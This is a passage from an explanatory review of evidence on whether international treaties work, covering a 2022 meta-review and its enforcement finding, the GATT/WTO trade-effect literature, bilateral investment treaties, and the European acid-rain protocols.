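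The apparent harm from the children's convention is harder to interpret. Nearly every country has ratified it, so researchers have few non-members for comparison and must rely mainly on differences in when countries joined. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that repressive governments may sign human rights treaties for diplomatic rewards, knowing they will face few consequences for breaking them. But this mostly explains why repressive governments join. The convention would cause harm only if joining also made governments behave worse, perhaps because diplomatic praise relieved them of pressure to reform.

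The same problem affects other treaties on the review's list of bad results. Yun's *Most international treaties are ineffective, Canadian study finds* names the Fourth Geneva Convention, which protects civilians in war, and the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. Down To Earth adds the European and American conventions on human rights. A treaty's place on this list does not mean that states should leave it.

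### Enforcement

The finding with the most influence on policy is that, in treaties outside trade and finance, only enforcement mechanisms were associated with better results. These mechanisms punish violations, for example with financial sanctions or expulsion. Hoffman and colleagues also examined transparency mechanisms, which make states share information; oversight mechanisms, which monitor states; and complaint mechanisms, which hear grievances. Poirier and Hoffman concluded that without enforcement mechanisms, future treaties outside trade and finance are "unlikely to be worth their considerable effort". In Democracy Without Borders, Hoffman called the finding immediately relevant to the negotiations on pandemics and plastic pollution.

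The evidence for this finding is very thin. Of the 33 treaties outside trade and finance, only two had an enforcement mechanism, and both were environmental. The analysis compares those two with 31 others, most of which deal with human rights, war or the sea. If the two did well because their problems were cheap to solve, or because their members were unusually committed, their success could easily have appeared in the meta-regression as an effect of enforcement. None of the human rights or security treaties in the review had such a mechanism, so the review has no direct evidence of what effect one would have there. Using this finding to argue for penalties in an agreement on frontier AI means extrapolating from two environmental treaties.

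Some of the review's findings may also be due to chance. The review reports separate results for six policy areas, four mechanisms, the kind of forum, its size and the stage of joining. With 13 independent tests and a 5 percent false-positive rate, there would be about an even chance of at least one false positive even if none of these factors made a difference. The protocol did plan to compare treaties by enforcement, but its enforcement category included "naming and shaming" as well as fines and legal penalties. The published analysis defines enforcement more narrowly.

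Eleven of the 20 trade and finance treaties had no enforcement mechanism, and Poirier told Nautilus that treaties in this group worked whether they had one or not. One possible reason is reciprocity, since states can respond to a broken promise on tariffs by raising their own, even if the text provides no penalty. If so, a written penalty would be only one way to deter violations. World Commerce Review's *Non-trade objectives in trade agreements* reports no significant improvement from enforceable provisions on labor and civil rights, so adding enforceable promises on other subjects to trade agreements does not seem to be enough to bring improvement there.

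The null results for transparency, oversight and complaint mechanisms do not show that inspections or public reports are useless.

### Forum and timing

Treaties negotiated through economic bodies such as the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) had measurable effects, but those negotiated through UN agencies and human rights organizations did not. This may just repeat the finding about trade, since economic bodies mostly negotiate economic treaties.

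The review also found that effects tend to shrink as the number of negotiating countries grows, though Poirier and Hoffman call this pattern suggestive. Poirier said that treaties with fewer than about five countries seemed to do better. He and Hoffman think large groups may weaken a text until everyone can accept it, which fits the argument that states comply well with shallow promises. But Poirier also suggested that members of a small group may already be like-minded, which would be a selection effect.

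A treaty's size is also hard to separate from its subject. Many of the small treaties are regional trade pacts, such as the Treaty of Asunción, which created the Mercosur trade bloc between Argentina, Brazil, Paraguay and Uruguay, while human rights treaties are often open to every country. The GATT fits the theory poorly, because it grew to more than 100 members and was still among the best performers. A fair test would compare large and small treaties on the same subject, but the review has too few treaties outside trade and human rights to do this well.

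Studies that measured from signing found the largest effects, those that started at ratification found much smaller ones, and those that started at entry into force found none. Hoffman and his colleagues infer that treaties work mainly through the attention and persuasion surrounding negotiations, and less through legal obligation. Poirier pointed to news coverage, civil society involvement and contacts between officials during negotiations.

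That could be true, but two other explanations would produce the same pattern. Governments may change their laws early because they intend to ratify. The prospect of legal obligation would then have caused the change, so obligation would matter a great deal. Or governments may sign when they are already changing policy for domestic reasons, which would be selection. To separate these explanations, a researcher would have to follow the same states under the same treaty through every stage. The meta-regression mostly compares different studies, which differ in much more than their starting date.

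### Fifty-three treaties out of 250,000

The significance statement of *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* extends the doubt about whether treaties work to all of the more than 250,000 that states have negotiated. The 53 treaties in the sample are about 0.02 percent of these. Most of the 250,000 are probably agreements between two states, which the review excluded, but 53 is still less than 2 percent of the roughly 3,000 multilateral treaties that Simmons counted as in effect. *Lessons for COP30*, an article on Earth.Org, mistakenly calls the review an analysis of 250,000 agreements.

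A random sample of 53 treaties could support conclusions about all treaties, but these 53 are the ones researchers chose to study. Researchers need data on many countries, some variation in who joined and when, and a question that journal editors find interesting. That favors famous treaties whose value people dispute over dull ones, such as agreements on delivering foreign mail or assigning radio frequencies. The dull ones may have large effects, because each government gains by following the same rules as the others, but researchers trying to measure those effects would struggle to find a comparable country outside the system. The omission probably makes treaties as a whole look less effective than they are, though nobody can say by how much. In York University's press release for the review, *Do international treaties actually work?* (2022), Poirier summarizes the evidence more fairly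 than the headlines do, saying that so few treaties have been evaluated that "we do not know" whether they serve their purpose.

The sample also has, on average, fewer than four estimates for each treaty it includes. Reviewers can avoid some of these problems by asking a narrower question. Breitmeier, Underdal and Young (2011) compared quantitative findings on environmental regimes alone. *Does the WTO Promote Trade?* (Campos, Larch and colleagues, 2025) covers 2,547 estimates from 71 papers on the World Trade Organization and the GATT, nearly 13 times as many estimates as Hoffman and colleagues had for all 53 treaties. It finds a positive effect on trade on average. Because all 71 papers study trade, reviewers can ask how large the effect is, as well as whether there is one.

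## Did joining the GATT and the WTO increase members' trade?

Most economists assumed that joining the GATT and the WTO increased members' trade until the early 2000s, when Andrew Rose looked for an effect and could not find one. Researchers have since produced more than 2,500 estimates. The average is positive, but some careful studies still find no effect. The results differ largely because researchers disagree about what to compare members' trade with.

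### What members promise

Twenty-three governments signed the GATT in 1947, and the WTO took over from it in 1995. Under the central rule, called most-favored-nation treatment, a member that lowers a tariff for one country must lower it for every other member too. Governments negotiated tariff cuts in eight rounds of talks between 1947 and 1994. Members also "bind" tariffs, promising not to raise them above a stated ceiling, and accept limits on import quotas.

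The exceptions are large. Members can give better terms to partners in a free trade area, or to poor countries. Under the GATT, a member could also refuse to apply the agreement to a newcomer, as 14 members did when Japan joined in 1955. A government that thinks another has broken the rules can bring a complaint and may eventually win the right to retaliate. However, the WTO's Appellate Body has been unable to hear appeals since December 2019 because the United States blocked the appointment of new judges.

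### The gravity model

Germany trades more with France than with Fiji, and it would do so without any treaty. To allow for such differences, researchers use a gravity model, which predicts trade between two countries from the size of their economies and the distance between them. A simple version is

log(trade) = a − b × log(distance) + c × log(GDP of one × GDP of the other) + other influences + γ₁ × Both + γ₂ × One + error

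Here a is a constant, and the regression estimates b and c from the data. The other influences include a shared language or border. "Both" equals 1 in years when both countries are members, "One" equals 1 in years when exactly one is, and each equals 0 otherwise. Both indicators are 0 for two non-members, so γ₁ measures how much more two members trade than an otherwise similar pair of non-members, and γ₂ measures the same for a pair with one member.

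Because the equation uses natural logarithms, each influence multiplies trade instead of adding to it. If b is 1.12, doubling the distance multiplies trade by 2 to the power of −1.12, or 0.46, a fall of 54 percent. An indicator with coefficient γ multiplies trade by exp(γ), so a coefficient of 0.21 multiplies trade by 1.23, an increase of 23 percent.

### Rose's null result

Rose (2004), in *Do We Really Know That the WTO Increases Trade?*, applied a gravity model to 175 countries over fifty years. The main results in the longer draft, Rose (2003), convert as follows:

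| Indicator | Coefficient | Difference in trade |
|---|---|---|
| Common language | 0.31 | 36% more |
| Shared land border | 0.53 | 70% more |
| Same regional trade agreement | 1.20 | 232% more |
| Both in the GATT or WTO | −0.04 | 4% less |
| One in the GATT or WTO | −0.06 | 6% less |

The standard error for two members was 0.05, so the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 13 percent less trade to 6 percent more. If the comparison is sound, this result rules out a large benefit. The method could also detect effects, since it found that trade more than doubled under the Generalized System of Preferences, through which rich countries charge lower tariffs on goods from poor ones.

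In the raw data, trade between a new member and existing members was flat or falling in the five years before entry and rose afterward. The rise disappeared once Rose controlled for income, distance and the other influences on trade. When he left distance and GDP out of the model, members seemed to trade about three and a half times as much as outsiders.

Rose tried many other versions. Of 80 estimates for pairs of countries that were both members, 39 were negative, and the median coefficient was 0.02. But when he added a fixed effect for each country, members traded 16 percent more than outsiders, and the coefficient was three times its standard error. Rose considered this small compared with the effect of regional agreements and the growth of world trade since the war, but many governments would welcome 16 percent more trade, and the figure is not far below the average that later researchers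 found.

### Who counts as a member

Goldstein, Rivers and Tomz (2007), in *Institutions in International Relations*, argued that Rose had counted many participants as outsiders. Colonial powers could apply the GATT to their colonies. A colony that became independent could keep applying the agreement for years without formally joining, and members kept applying it to the new country. Japan and several other countries took part provisionally while they negotiated entry. All of these participants gave and received most-favored-nation treatment.

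Counting participants as outsiders makes the effect look smaller. Suppose the GATT raises trade between two countries from 100 to 140, but half of the pairs counted as outsiders are taking part. The average "outsider" pair then trades 120, and the apparent effect is 17 percent instead of 40.

Goldstein and colleagues also added data for 1946 and 1947. Rose's data began in 1948, when the founders were already members, so a model that compares each pair of countries with its own past could not use the founders' entry to estimate the effect of membership. When Goldstein and colleagues counted only formal members, two members traded 7 percent more than two outsiders. When they also counted the other participants, the figure was about 43 percent, and it was similar for both groups.

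The estimated effect was largest at the start, at 136 percent until the second round of talks ended in 1949. It was 24 percent after the Tokyo Round of 1979 and about 10 percent, not statistically distinguishable from zero, after the Uruguay Round of 1994. The first figure is suspect because the years before the GATT were also the first two after the Second World War, when trade in much of Europe had barely recovered, and several founders were European. By the 1990s, so few countries remained outside that the comparison between members and non-members was weak.

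In *The WTO Promotes Trade, Strongly But Unevenly* (2007), Subramanian and Wei expected trade to grow mainly where member governments had reduced barriers. Industrial countries had cut tariffs but kept high barriers on food and clothing, which developing countries wanted to export. The rules largely excused developing countries from cutting their own tariffs.

Subramanian and Wei (2007) found that members traded 22 percent less than non-members when all members were treated alike. They then separated industrial from developing countries and found that membership raised industrial countries' imports by about 175 percent, while the effect for developing countries was unstable and often indistinguishable from zero. Trade did not increase in sectors that governments had not opened. They estimated that world trade in 2000 was about 120 percent higher than it would have been without the WTO, but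 acknowledged that this was probably too high because some trade between members replaced imports from non-members.

They also assumed that the WTO adds nothing for two countries that already have a free trade agreement. Goldstein and colleagues tested and rejected this assumption. They estimated that the GATT and WTO raised trade by 55 percent for pairs of countries that already had a closer arrangement, such as a free trade agreement or a colonial tie, and by 43 percent for pairs that did not.

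### Imports compared with what?

Trade between two countries also depends on how easily each can trade with others. Australia and New Zealand trade heavily with each other partly because both are far from almost everyone else. Economists now usually account for this by giving every exporter and every importer a separate fixed effect for each year. These country-year controls also remove the effect of anything else that changes a country's trade with all its partners equally, such as a recession.

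Country-year controls can also remove much of the treaty's effect, because most members charge non-members the same tariffs they charge each other. Suppose a country buys 100 units from its own producers, 10 from a WTO member and 10 from a non-member. It then joins the WTO, lowers its tariffs for everyone, and buys 13 units from each foreign country and 94 at home. Imports from the member have not grown relative to imports from the non-member, so a model with country-year controls and only international trade will find no effect. If the data include domestic sales, the researcher can see that imports from each country rose from 10 percent of domestic sales to 13.8 percent, an increase of 38 percent.

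Studies that use country-year controls and leave out domestic sales have tended to support Rose. *Is the WTO mystery really solved?* (Roy 2011) also included pairs of countries that did not trade at all, which many earlier researchers had dropped because zero has no logarithm. The effect of membership disappeared, except between 1950 and 1960, when it appeared only if informal participants were counted as members.

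Esteve-Pérez, Gil-Pareja and Llorca-Vivero (2019), in *Does the GATT/WTO promote trade?*, used a Poisson model, which can include zero trade flows and gives more weight to large ones. With country-year controls and a fixed effect for every pair of countries, they found no effect of membership on trade. An ordinary regression on the logarithm of trade, with the same controls, gave an increase of 16 to 18 percent. The results may differ because the benefits went mainly to small countries, whose trade has little weight in the Poisson model. The researchers found some support for this explanation when they analyzed shares of trade instead of totals.

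Larch, Monteiro and colleagues (2019), in *On the Effects of GATT/WTO Membership on Trade*, added domestic sales to data on manufacturing trade from 1980 to 2016. They estimated that membership raised trade by 171 percent between two members and by 88 percent between a member and an outsider. Without domestic sales, the estimated effect on trade between two members was slightly negative. In the published version, *On the trade effects of GATT/WTO membership* (2025), the estimated increases were 139 and 72 percent.

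Including domestic sales fixes one problem but creates another. A country that abandons central planning will probably import more relative to what it buys at home. If it joins the WTO at about the same time, the estimated effect of membership may include the whole change. Larch and colleagues controlled for the worldwide growth of trade relative to domestic sales, but this does not remove the effect of reforms in a single country.

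### What 71 papers show together

In the papers that Campos and colleagues reviewed, the average coefficient for pairs of countries that were both members was 0.21, or 23 percent more trade (95 percent confidence interval roughly 15 to 32 percent). For pairs with only one member, it was 0.13, or 14 percent more trade (about 5 to 23 percent). Individual coefficients ranged from −5.67 to 8.01. The highest would mean that membership multiplied trade by about 3,000, so some of these models were clearly not measuring a treaty effect.

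Differences in method explained part of the spread in the estimates. With other choices held constant, leaving out domestic sales lowered the coefficient for pairs of members by about 0.35, and using a model other than Poisson raised it by 0.24. Campos and colleagues estimated that if every paper had followed what they consider best practice, which includes counting domestic sales, the average estimate would have been about 50 percent. Two of the five authors, Mario Larch and Yoto Yotov, had also worked on the study that brought domestic sales into this debate, so the adjusted figure is not independent support for counting domestic sales.

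The review found no clear sign of publication bias. If researchers had published mainly positive results, the least precise estimates would tend to be the largest, because an imprecise estimate has to be large to be statistically significant. For trade between two members, the less precise estimates were if anything smaller. Campos and colleagues suggest that Rose's early null result helped prevent bias by making findings on either side of the debate worth publishing.

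They also ran their own models on data from 1948 to 2019 that included domestic sales. In one version, membership raised trade between two members by 54 percent. The estimate was 38 percent in a second version, which controlled for the worldwide fall in the cost of trading across borders. They describe these as upper and lower bounds, since the GATT may have caused some of that fall.

The true effect could still lie outside this range. When Campos and colleagues estimated separate effects for pairs of countries with one member and pairs with two, the results varied widely between databases. With a WTO database of manufacturing trade covering the same years as the study by Larch and colleagues, the more cautious version gave an increase of 23 percent for pairs with two members, with a confidence interval from about 17 percent less trade to 83 percent more.

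The gains also differed by sector. Membership raised trade in agriculture and manufacturing two to three times as much as it raised trade in services. In agriculture it mainly helped developing and emerging economies export, while in mining and energy it mainly helped rich countries sell to poorer ones.

Across all goods, Campos and colleagues found that the gains came mostly from trade involving at least one developing or emerging economy. They found no clear effect on trade among rich countries, perhaps because the European Union and similar arrangements mattered more there. Earlier researchers had found nearly the opposite. Goldstein and colleagues estimated an increase of 71 percent in trade between two industrial countries and 33 percent between two developing ones, and Subramanian and Wei found an even larger gap.

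Some of this disagreement may come from the timing and terms of entry. Dutt (2020), in *The WTO Is Not Passé*, found that the effect grows with years of membership and is strongest for imports by developing countries that went through a demanding entry process. But rich countries made the deepest tariff cuts under the GATT, so if those cuts were the main cause, rich countries should have gained a great deal from trading with each other. The evidence that membership raised trade is better than the evidence on how it did so.

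### Did governments change their policies?

All of these estimates are of trade, and there is much less evidence on what governments did.

According to Subramanian and Wei, industrial countries' average tariffs fell from over 15 percent in 1947 to about 4.5 percent by the time they wrote. We can't tell how much of this large fall the GATT caused, because most of the big industrial economies belonged to it from its early years, which leaves no good group of outsiders for comparison.

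Developing countries promised much less than industrial countries did. Until the Uruguay Round, they had bound, or set ceilings on, less than a third of their tariffs, while industrial countries had bound nearly 85 percent. The ceilings they did set were typically 10 to 15 percentage points above the tariffs they charged, so they could comply without changing anything. Developing countries that joined after the WTO was founded faced stricter terms. They bound 94 percent of their industrial tariffs, at an average ceiling of 17 percent, while older developing members bound 58 percent, at an average of 33 percent.

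In another paper, Rose compared the policies of members and outsiders directly. NBER's *Does the World Trade Organization Actually Promote World Trade?* reports that he found membership did not lead to more open trade policies, and that he suggested this might be why he had found no effect on trade. His explanation was that the GATT had seldom forced developing countries to lower their barriers, and that members often gave outsiders the same terms they gave each other. However, a comparison of current policies can miss one of the main effects of a binding, which is to prevent future tariff increases.

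Membership can increase trade by removing the threat of higher tariffs, as it did when China joined the WTO in 2001. The United States had charged China its ordinary low tariffs since the 1980s, but Congress had to renew this treatment every year. China's entry made the low rates permanent but changed few of the tariffs themselves, so its effect would barely appear in tariff data. Larch and colleagues cite an estimate by Kyle Handley and Nuno Limão that the reduced uncertainty accounted for 22 percent of the growth in Chinese exports to the United States after China joined. The United States still imposed large new tariffs on Chinese goods from 2018.

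Data on individual products can show effects of tariff cuts that don't appear in total trade. Gowa and Hicks (2018), in *“Big” Treaties, Small Effects*, used such data to study 27 agreements that the United States made under a 1934 trade law. The agreements greatly increased American imports of specific products from specific countries, but did not raise total imports from the treaty partners. The GATT's negotiators bargained in the same way, so governments may have cut tariffs and companies may have responded even if studies find no effect on total trade.

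### Could selection explain the result?

Governments often apply to join after deciding to open their economies, and fixed effects for pairs of countries cannot correct for that. Rose thought this selection would make the WTO look more effective than it was, which made his null result more surprising. He tried to correct for it using measures of democracy and civil rights as instruments, but they predicted membership too poorly to be useful.

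Chang and Lee (2007), in *The WTO Trade Effect*, used matching instead and, unlike Rose, found that membership raised trade. Larch and colleagues report that Chang and Lee's estimates of the increase when both countries are members range from 74 to 277 percent. But matching cannot correct for reform plans that the data do not record. In placebo tests by Chaudoin and colleagues, WTO membership seemed to affect even torture, which is another reason not to assume that a positive coefficient shows an effect of membership.

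Colonial powers decided whether their colonies would take part in the GATT, so a colony's own plans to open its economy cannot explain why it took part. Goldstein and colleagues found that informal participants, most of which were colonies or former colonies, gained about as much trade as formal members. This is some evidence that selection does not explain the whole gain. It is not conclusive, because the colonial powers chose which colonies to include, and because recovery from the war and then independence were changing the colonies' trade anyway.

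A positive effect on trade still seems more likely than none. Rose's own data show that countries with higher tariffs trade less, and imports responded to the tariff cuts negotiated in the 1934 agreements. The size of the effect is much less certain. Selection could account for a good part of the 38 to 54 percent that Campos and colleagues estimated, and the figures above 100 percent probably include the effects of reforms that governments would have made without the WTO.

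## Do bilateral investment treaties attract foreign investment?

Bilateral investment treaties probably attract some foreign investment, but the estimated gains are small, and researchers still disagree about whether they are real. This is surprising because the treaties are unusually easy to enforce. Under most of them, a company can take a foreign government to an international tribunal and win compensation, whereas only governments can bring complaints at the WTO.

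### What the treaties promise

A bilateral investment treaty protects investors from each of two countries when they invest in the other. Governments have signed about 3,000 of them, mostly since 1990. *Do Bilateral Investment Treaties Attract Foreign Direct Investment?* (Hallward-Driemeier 2003) describes the usual terms. The host state, which receives the investment, may expropriate property (take it from its owner) only for a public purpose, without discrimination, by due process of law and with compensation. Many treaties also require compensation for measures that substantially reduce the value of an investment without taking it from the investor.

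Companies have used this kind of wording to challenge ordinary regulation. The Canadian company Methanex claimed about $970 million from the United States after California banned a fuel additive, but it lost. It brought the claim under the North American Free Trade Agreement, whose investment chapter resembles a bilateral investment treaty.

Three arbitrators usually decide such a claim, and each side chooses one of them. Moehlecke and Wellhausen (2022), in *Political Risk and International Investment Law*, report that 95 percent of 2,575 important investment agreements allow this kind of arbitration. A government that loses does not have to reverse its decision, but it owes compensation, typically tens of millions of dollars and occasionally billions, and has no substantive right of appeal. Investors had filed 1,104 known cases under treaties by the end of 2020. Developing countries won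 about 36 percent of their concluded cases with known results and lost about 33 percent. Most of the rest ended in settlements or stopped before a ruling.

Host states accept this risk so that foreign investors will trust their promises. Suppose a foreign company can build a mine for $100 million, and would get back $130 million at the tax rate the government promises. Once the mine is built, the company can't move it, so the government could raise taxes and take an extra $50 million. A company that foresees this expects to get back only $80 million and stays away, although both sides would have gained from the mine. If a treaty would force the government to repay the $50 million, the government gains nothing by breaking its promise, and the company can safely invest. The benefit should be largest where investors can't rely on local courts.

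Rich countries have rarely signed these treaties with each other. Hallward-Driemeier suggests that they may see no need for them, or may not want to give foreign companies such rights at home. Opposition from the United States, Canada and France ended talks on a multilateral investment agreement in 1998, according to Gantz (2024), in *Does the EU’s Exit From the Energy Charter Treaty Foreshadow the Demise of ISDS?*

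### Investment with and without a treaty

Hallward-Driemeier studied foreign direct investment, in which a company buys or builds a lasting business abroad. Her data covered investment from 20 rich countries in 31 developing ones between 1980 and 2000. The share of this investment that fell under a treaty rose from less than 5 percent to about half, but mostly because more pairs of countries signed treaties. When she compared each pair with its own past and controlled for influences such as income and inflation, she found no significant change in the amount invested after ratification, and the estimate was, if anything, negative.

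Governments may be more likely to sign treaties with countries whose companies already invest heavily. To allow for this, Hallward-Driemeier used the number of treaties the host had with other countries as an instrument. A treaty between India and France might make India more likely to sign one with the United States, but it should not directly affect American companies' investment in India. With this instrument, the estimated effect on the amount of investment became negative and statistically significant, while the effect on investment relative to the size of the host's economy remained statistically insignificant.

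A promise of compensation seems unlikely to drive investors away, so the negative estimate casts some doubt on the instrument. Governments may sign many treaties when they are struggling to attract investors, in which case the number of treaties would partly reflect that difficulty.

Hallward-Driemeier also found some evidence that treaties worked better in countries with good domestic institutions. This fits poorly with the theory that treaties make up for bad courts.

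Neumayer and Spess's *Do bilateral investment treaties increase foreign direct investment to developing countries?* (2005) found that developing countries that had signed more treaties received substantially more foreign investment in total. But governments often sign treaties while also selling state companies and lifting restrictions on foreign owners, and those reforms could attract investors by themselves. Small, defensible changes to the model also remove much of the result's statistical significance.

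Aisbett, in *Bilateral Investment Treaties and Foreign Direct Investment* (2009), used data on investment from rich countries in 28 low- and middle-income countries. She found a strong correlation between treaties and investment, but it disappeared once she accounted for which countries chose to sign. Kerner, in *Why Should I Believe You?* (2009), also corrected for selection but found that treaties increased investment, even from countries whose companies they did not protect. A government that signs a treaty with Germany exposes itself to expensive claims from German companies, which may convince French companies that it intends to behave well. Aisbett tested for such a signal and found no evidence of it. If Kerner is right, comparisons between German and French investors understate the treaty's effect, because it attracts both.

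Studies of the treaties' wording also reach conflicting results. If enforcement attracts investors, treaties that guarantee arbitration should attract more investment. Yackee (2008), in *Bilateral Investment Treaties, Credible Commitment, and the Rule of (International) Law*, found no clear link to investment even for treaties with this guarantee. Frenkel and Walter (2017), in *Do Bilateral Investment Treaties Attract Foreign Direct Investment?*, covered 1,676 treaties and found more investment where the provisions for settling disputes were stronger.

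### What the pooled estimates show

Bellak (2015), in *Economic Impact of Investment Agreements*, pooled results from 40 studies. The average gain in foreign investment was between 4 and 13 percent, depending on how the studies measured investment. After he corrected for publication bias, the gain in annual investment fell to 2.3 percent.

Brada, Drabek and Iwasaki (2021), in *Does Investor Protection Increase Foreign Direct Investment?*, pooled 74 studies, which included 1,290 estimates for bilateral investment treaties. They converted each estimate to a partial correlation, which measures how closely treaties and investment move together once the study's other variables are held constant. It runs from −1 to 1, and the formula is

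r = t / √(t² + df)

Here t is the estimate divided by its standard error, and df is roughly the number of observations minus the number of quantities the model estimates. If t is 2, the partial correlation r is about 0.2 when df is 100 and 0.02 when df is 10,000. A partial correlation therefore does not grow just because a study is large. The Z-statistics in the 2022 review of treaties had that problem.

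| Method of pooling | Partial correlation |
|---|---|
| Simple average | 0.047 |
| Random-effects average | 0.039 |
| Only the 146 estimates with adequate power | 0.014 |
| After correction for publication bias | 0.016 to 0.017 |

All of these are below 0.07, a common cutoff for a "very small" effect in economics. Brada and colleagues concluded that the effect was small enough to count as zero, which seems too strong. The cutoff comes from a survey of economic research in which a quarter of the results were smaller than 0.07, so it shows how a result compares with others but not how much investment a treaty attracts.

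Investment between two countries varies a great deal for reasons unrelated to treaties, so even a useful treaty may have a low partial correlation with investment. To convert a partial correlation into an effect, we multiply it by the standard deviation of investment and divide by the standard deviation of treaty membership, both measured after allowing for the other variables. Suppose the standard deviations are 1.5 for the logarithm of investment and 0.3 for treaty membership. A partial correlation of 0.016 then gives a coefficient of 0.08, or about 8 percent more investment, and 0.039 gives about 22 percent. With these invented but not extreme numbers, a "negligible" correlation could mean a gain that many governments would welcome.

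The evidence of publication bias is fairly strong. Of the 1,290 estimates, 1,020 were positive, and the formal tests for bilateral investment treaties also indicated bias. (One sentence in the paper says that only studies of regional trade agreements showed bias, but the paper's own summary of the tests contradicts this.) But the typical estimate had only about a 14 percent chance of detecting an effect as small as the average, so many of the null results are very weak evidence against an effect.

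Brada and colleagues found larger effects in studies of investment from rich countries, which supply most of it. When they estimated what studies with the best methods would find, the effect rose to a level they considered small but relevant in practice.

### What happened when treaties ended

Governments have ended more than 400 investment agreements, usually to replace them with new ones. India went further in 2016, when it began ending its treaties in large numbers. These exits are a better test of whether treaties attract investment than signings are. India could leave many of the treaties only after their initial terms had expired, so the timing depended less on how much each partner was investing.

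Kotyrlo and Kalachyhin (2023), in *The effects of India's bilateral investment treaties termination on foreign direct investment*, used difference-in-differences and synthetic control, and found that investment from countries that lost their treaties fell significantly. But companies can route money through a subsidiary in a country that still has a treaty, which can badly distort the comparison. Suppose investment from countries that lost their treaties falls from 100 to 85, and the missing 15 arrives through countries that kept theirs, whose total rises from 100 to 115. A difference-in-differences study will show a loss of 30, although India has lost nothing. Investment in India from countries that kept their treaties rose in 2017, when many of the terminations took effect, so at least some rerouting is likely. Rerouting would still suggest that companies value the protection enough to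 restructure their investments to keep it.

Kim and Steinbach, in *Rising Protectionism and Foreign Direct Investment*, studied individual investment transactions around the world from 2003 to 2018. They used a gravity model with controls for each pair of countries and for each country in each year. Agreements that entered into force before 2010 raised investment by 10.4 percent, and ending an agreement reduced it by 10.6 percent. Later agreements, which generally protect investors less, had no detectable effect. Terminations reduced purchases of existing businesses more than they reduced investment in new ones.

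Public Citizen, an American advocacy group that opposes investor-state arbitration, looked at five countries that terminated investment treaties and reports that investment from the former treaty partner rose after more than half of the terminations. This is weak evidence because it doesn't include an estimate of what investment would have been if the treaties had stayed in force.

The studies of terminations are the best reason to think that the effect is not zero, though rerouting makes its size uncertain.

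### How governments responded to claims

Investment treaties may help governments that keep their promises and hurt those that don't. *Contingent Credibility* (Allee and Peinhardt 2011) found that treaties increased investment only in countries that investors did not later take to the World Bank's arbitration center. Investment fell in countries that faced a case there, and fell further in those that lost. This fits the idea that arbitration makes broken promises public. But claims often follow a seizure of property or an economic crisis, either of which could frighten investors even if nobody sued.

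Lauge Poulsen and Emma Aisbett found in 2013 that a government became significantly less likely to sign new treaties after an investor brought a claim against it. This suggests that many officials had not understood the risk of claims when they signed. If so, their signatures were poor signals of commitment, because a government that sees no risk in a promise may make it without intending to keep it. The treaty could still restrain the government later, once it understood the risk.

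Thompson, Broude and Haftel (2019), in *Once Bitten, Twice Shy?*, found that governments that had faced claims tended to end their existing agreements or renegotiate them to leave more room for regulation.

It is harder to tell whether the threat of claims stops governments from regulating, which critics call "regulatory chill", because researchers would have to identify laws that governments would have passed without the treaties. Carolina Moehlecke looked for an effect in tobacco control, where Philip Morris challenged packaging rules in Uruguay and Australia and lost both cases. She concluded that such disputes posed only a limited challenge to states' freedom to regulate. Krzysztof Pelc studied 742 disputes and suggested that some companies bring weak claims against regulation partly to deter other governments. His evidence is indirect, since a company may also bring a weak claim because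 it overestimates its chances.

### Why strong enforcement may bring little investment

Enforcement can deter only companies and governments that know about it. According to Moehlecke and Wellhausen, corporate lawyers were largely unaware of investor-state arbitration for decades, and investors began to use it in earnest only in the late 1990s. Brada and colleagues note that an arbitration case can cost more than $5 million, that investors have at best an even chance of winning, and that arbitrators often award less than the company says it lost. A small company might reasonably ignore a treaty it could not afford to use.

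As the number of treaties grew, governments signed more of them with countries that had little money to invest abroad. Those treaties could not have attracted much investment, however well they worked. A treaty also does not provide customers, roads or skilled workers. By 2000, Brazil had ratified no bilateral investment treaties but was one of the largest recipients of foreign investment among developing countries. Countries in sub-Saharan Africa had signed agreements and still struggled to attract it.

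The 2022 review of treaties, which excluded bilateral ones, found that enforcement was associated with better results outside trade and finance. Investment treaties show why penalties may not be enough. A treaty can make a government pay for breaking its promise, and perhaps make it more careful, but the investment it is meant to attract must come from companies that have promised nothing and may have better places to invest.

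## Have pollution and climate treaties cut emissions?

Some pollution and climate treaties probably have cut emissions, but as with investment treaties, estimates vary widely, and researchers have reached opposite conclusions about the same treaty. Much of the disagreement is about measurement, especially about when a treaty began to influence its members.

### Acid rain in Europe

In the 1960s, scientists began to link acid lakes in Scandinavia to sulfur emitted elsewhere in Europe. In 1979, European and North American governments agreed on a convention about air pollution that crosses borders, which contained general principles but no targets. Governments added targets later, in separate protocols that each state could accept or refuse. Members of the Helsinki Protocol of 1985 promised to cut their sulfur dioxide emissions by at least 30 percent from 1980 levels by 1993.

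Three studies published between 2005 and 2011 compared European members of the Helsinki Protocol with European non-members, and none found a significant effect. Isaksen, in *Have international pollution protocols made a difference?* (2018; journal version 2020), concluded that the protocol did have an effect. She used synthetic controls built from countries around the world, with data going back to 1970. Looking beyond Europe matters because European non-members may have copied their neighbors' policies or bought the same cleaner technology, which would hide an effect. She left out Germany, Poland and other countries where the end of communism had transformed industry.

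Isaksen estimated that the Helsinki Protocol had reduced members' sulfur emissions by 23 percent after five years and 22 percent after ten. The estimated reductions in nitrogen oxides under the Sofia Protocol of 1988 were 11 percent after five years and 18 percent after ten. For volatile organic compounds (vapors from fuels, paints and solvents) under the Geneva Protocol of 1991, they were 15 and 20 percent.

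She also compared what members had promised with what happened:

| Protocol | Promise | Actual change | Estimated change without the protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helsinki | Cut sulfur dioxide by 30% between 1980 and 1993 | −49% | −27% |
| Sofia | Emit no more nitrogen oxides in 1994 than in 1987 | None | +20% |
| Geneva | For most members, cut volatile organic compounds by 30% by 1999 | −37.5% | −20.5% |

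If these estimates are right, members of the Helsinki Protocol would have come close to their target without it, and almost all of the estimated effect consists of cuts beyond what they had promised. The protocol may have encouraged governments to do more than it required, or something else may have been reducing their emissions. Members of the Sofia Protocol, by contrast, only kept their emissions level, but those emissions might have risen considerably without it.

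### The choice of start date

The Helsinki result depends heavily on the start date Isaksen chose. She started in 1980, the year after the convention, and nearly all of the gap between members and their synthetic controls opened in the next five years, before governments signed the protocol in July 1985. When she started instead in 1987, the year the protocol entered into force, members' emissions had already fallen and the effect disappeared.

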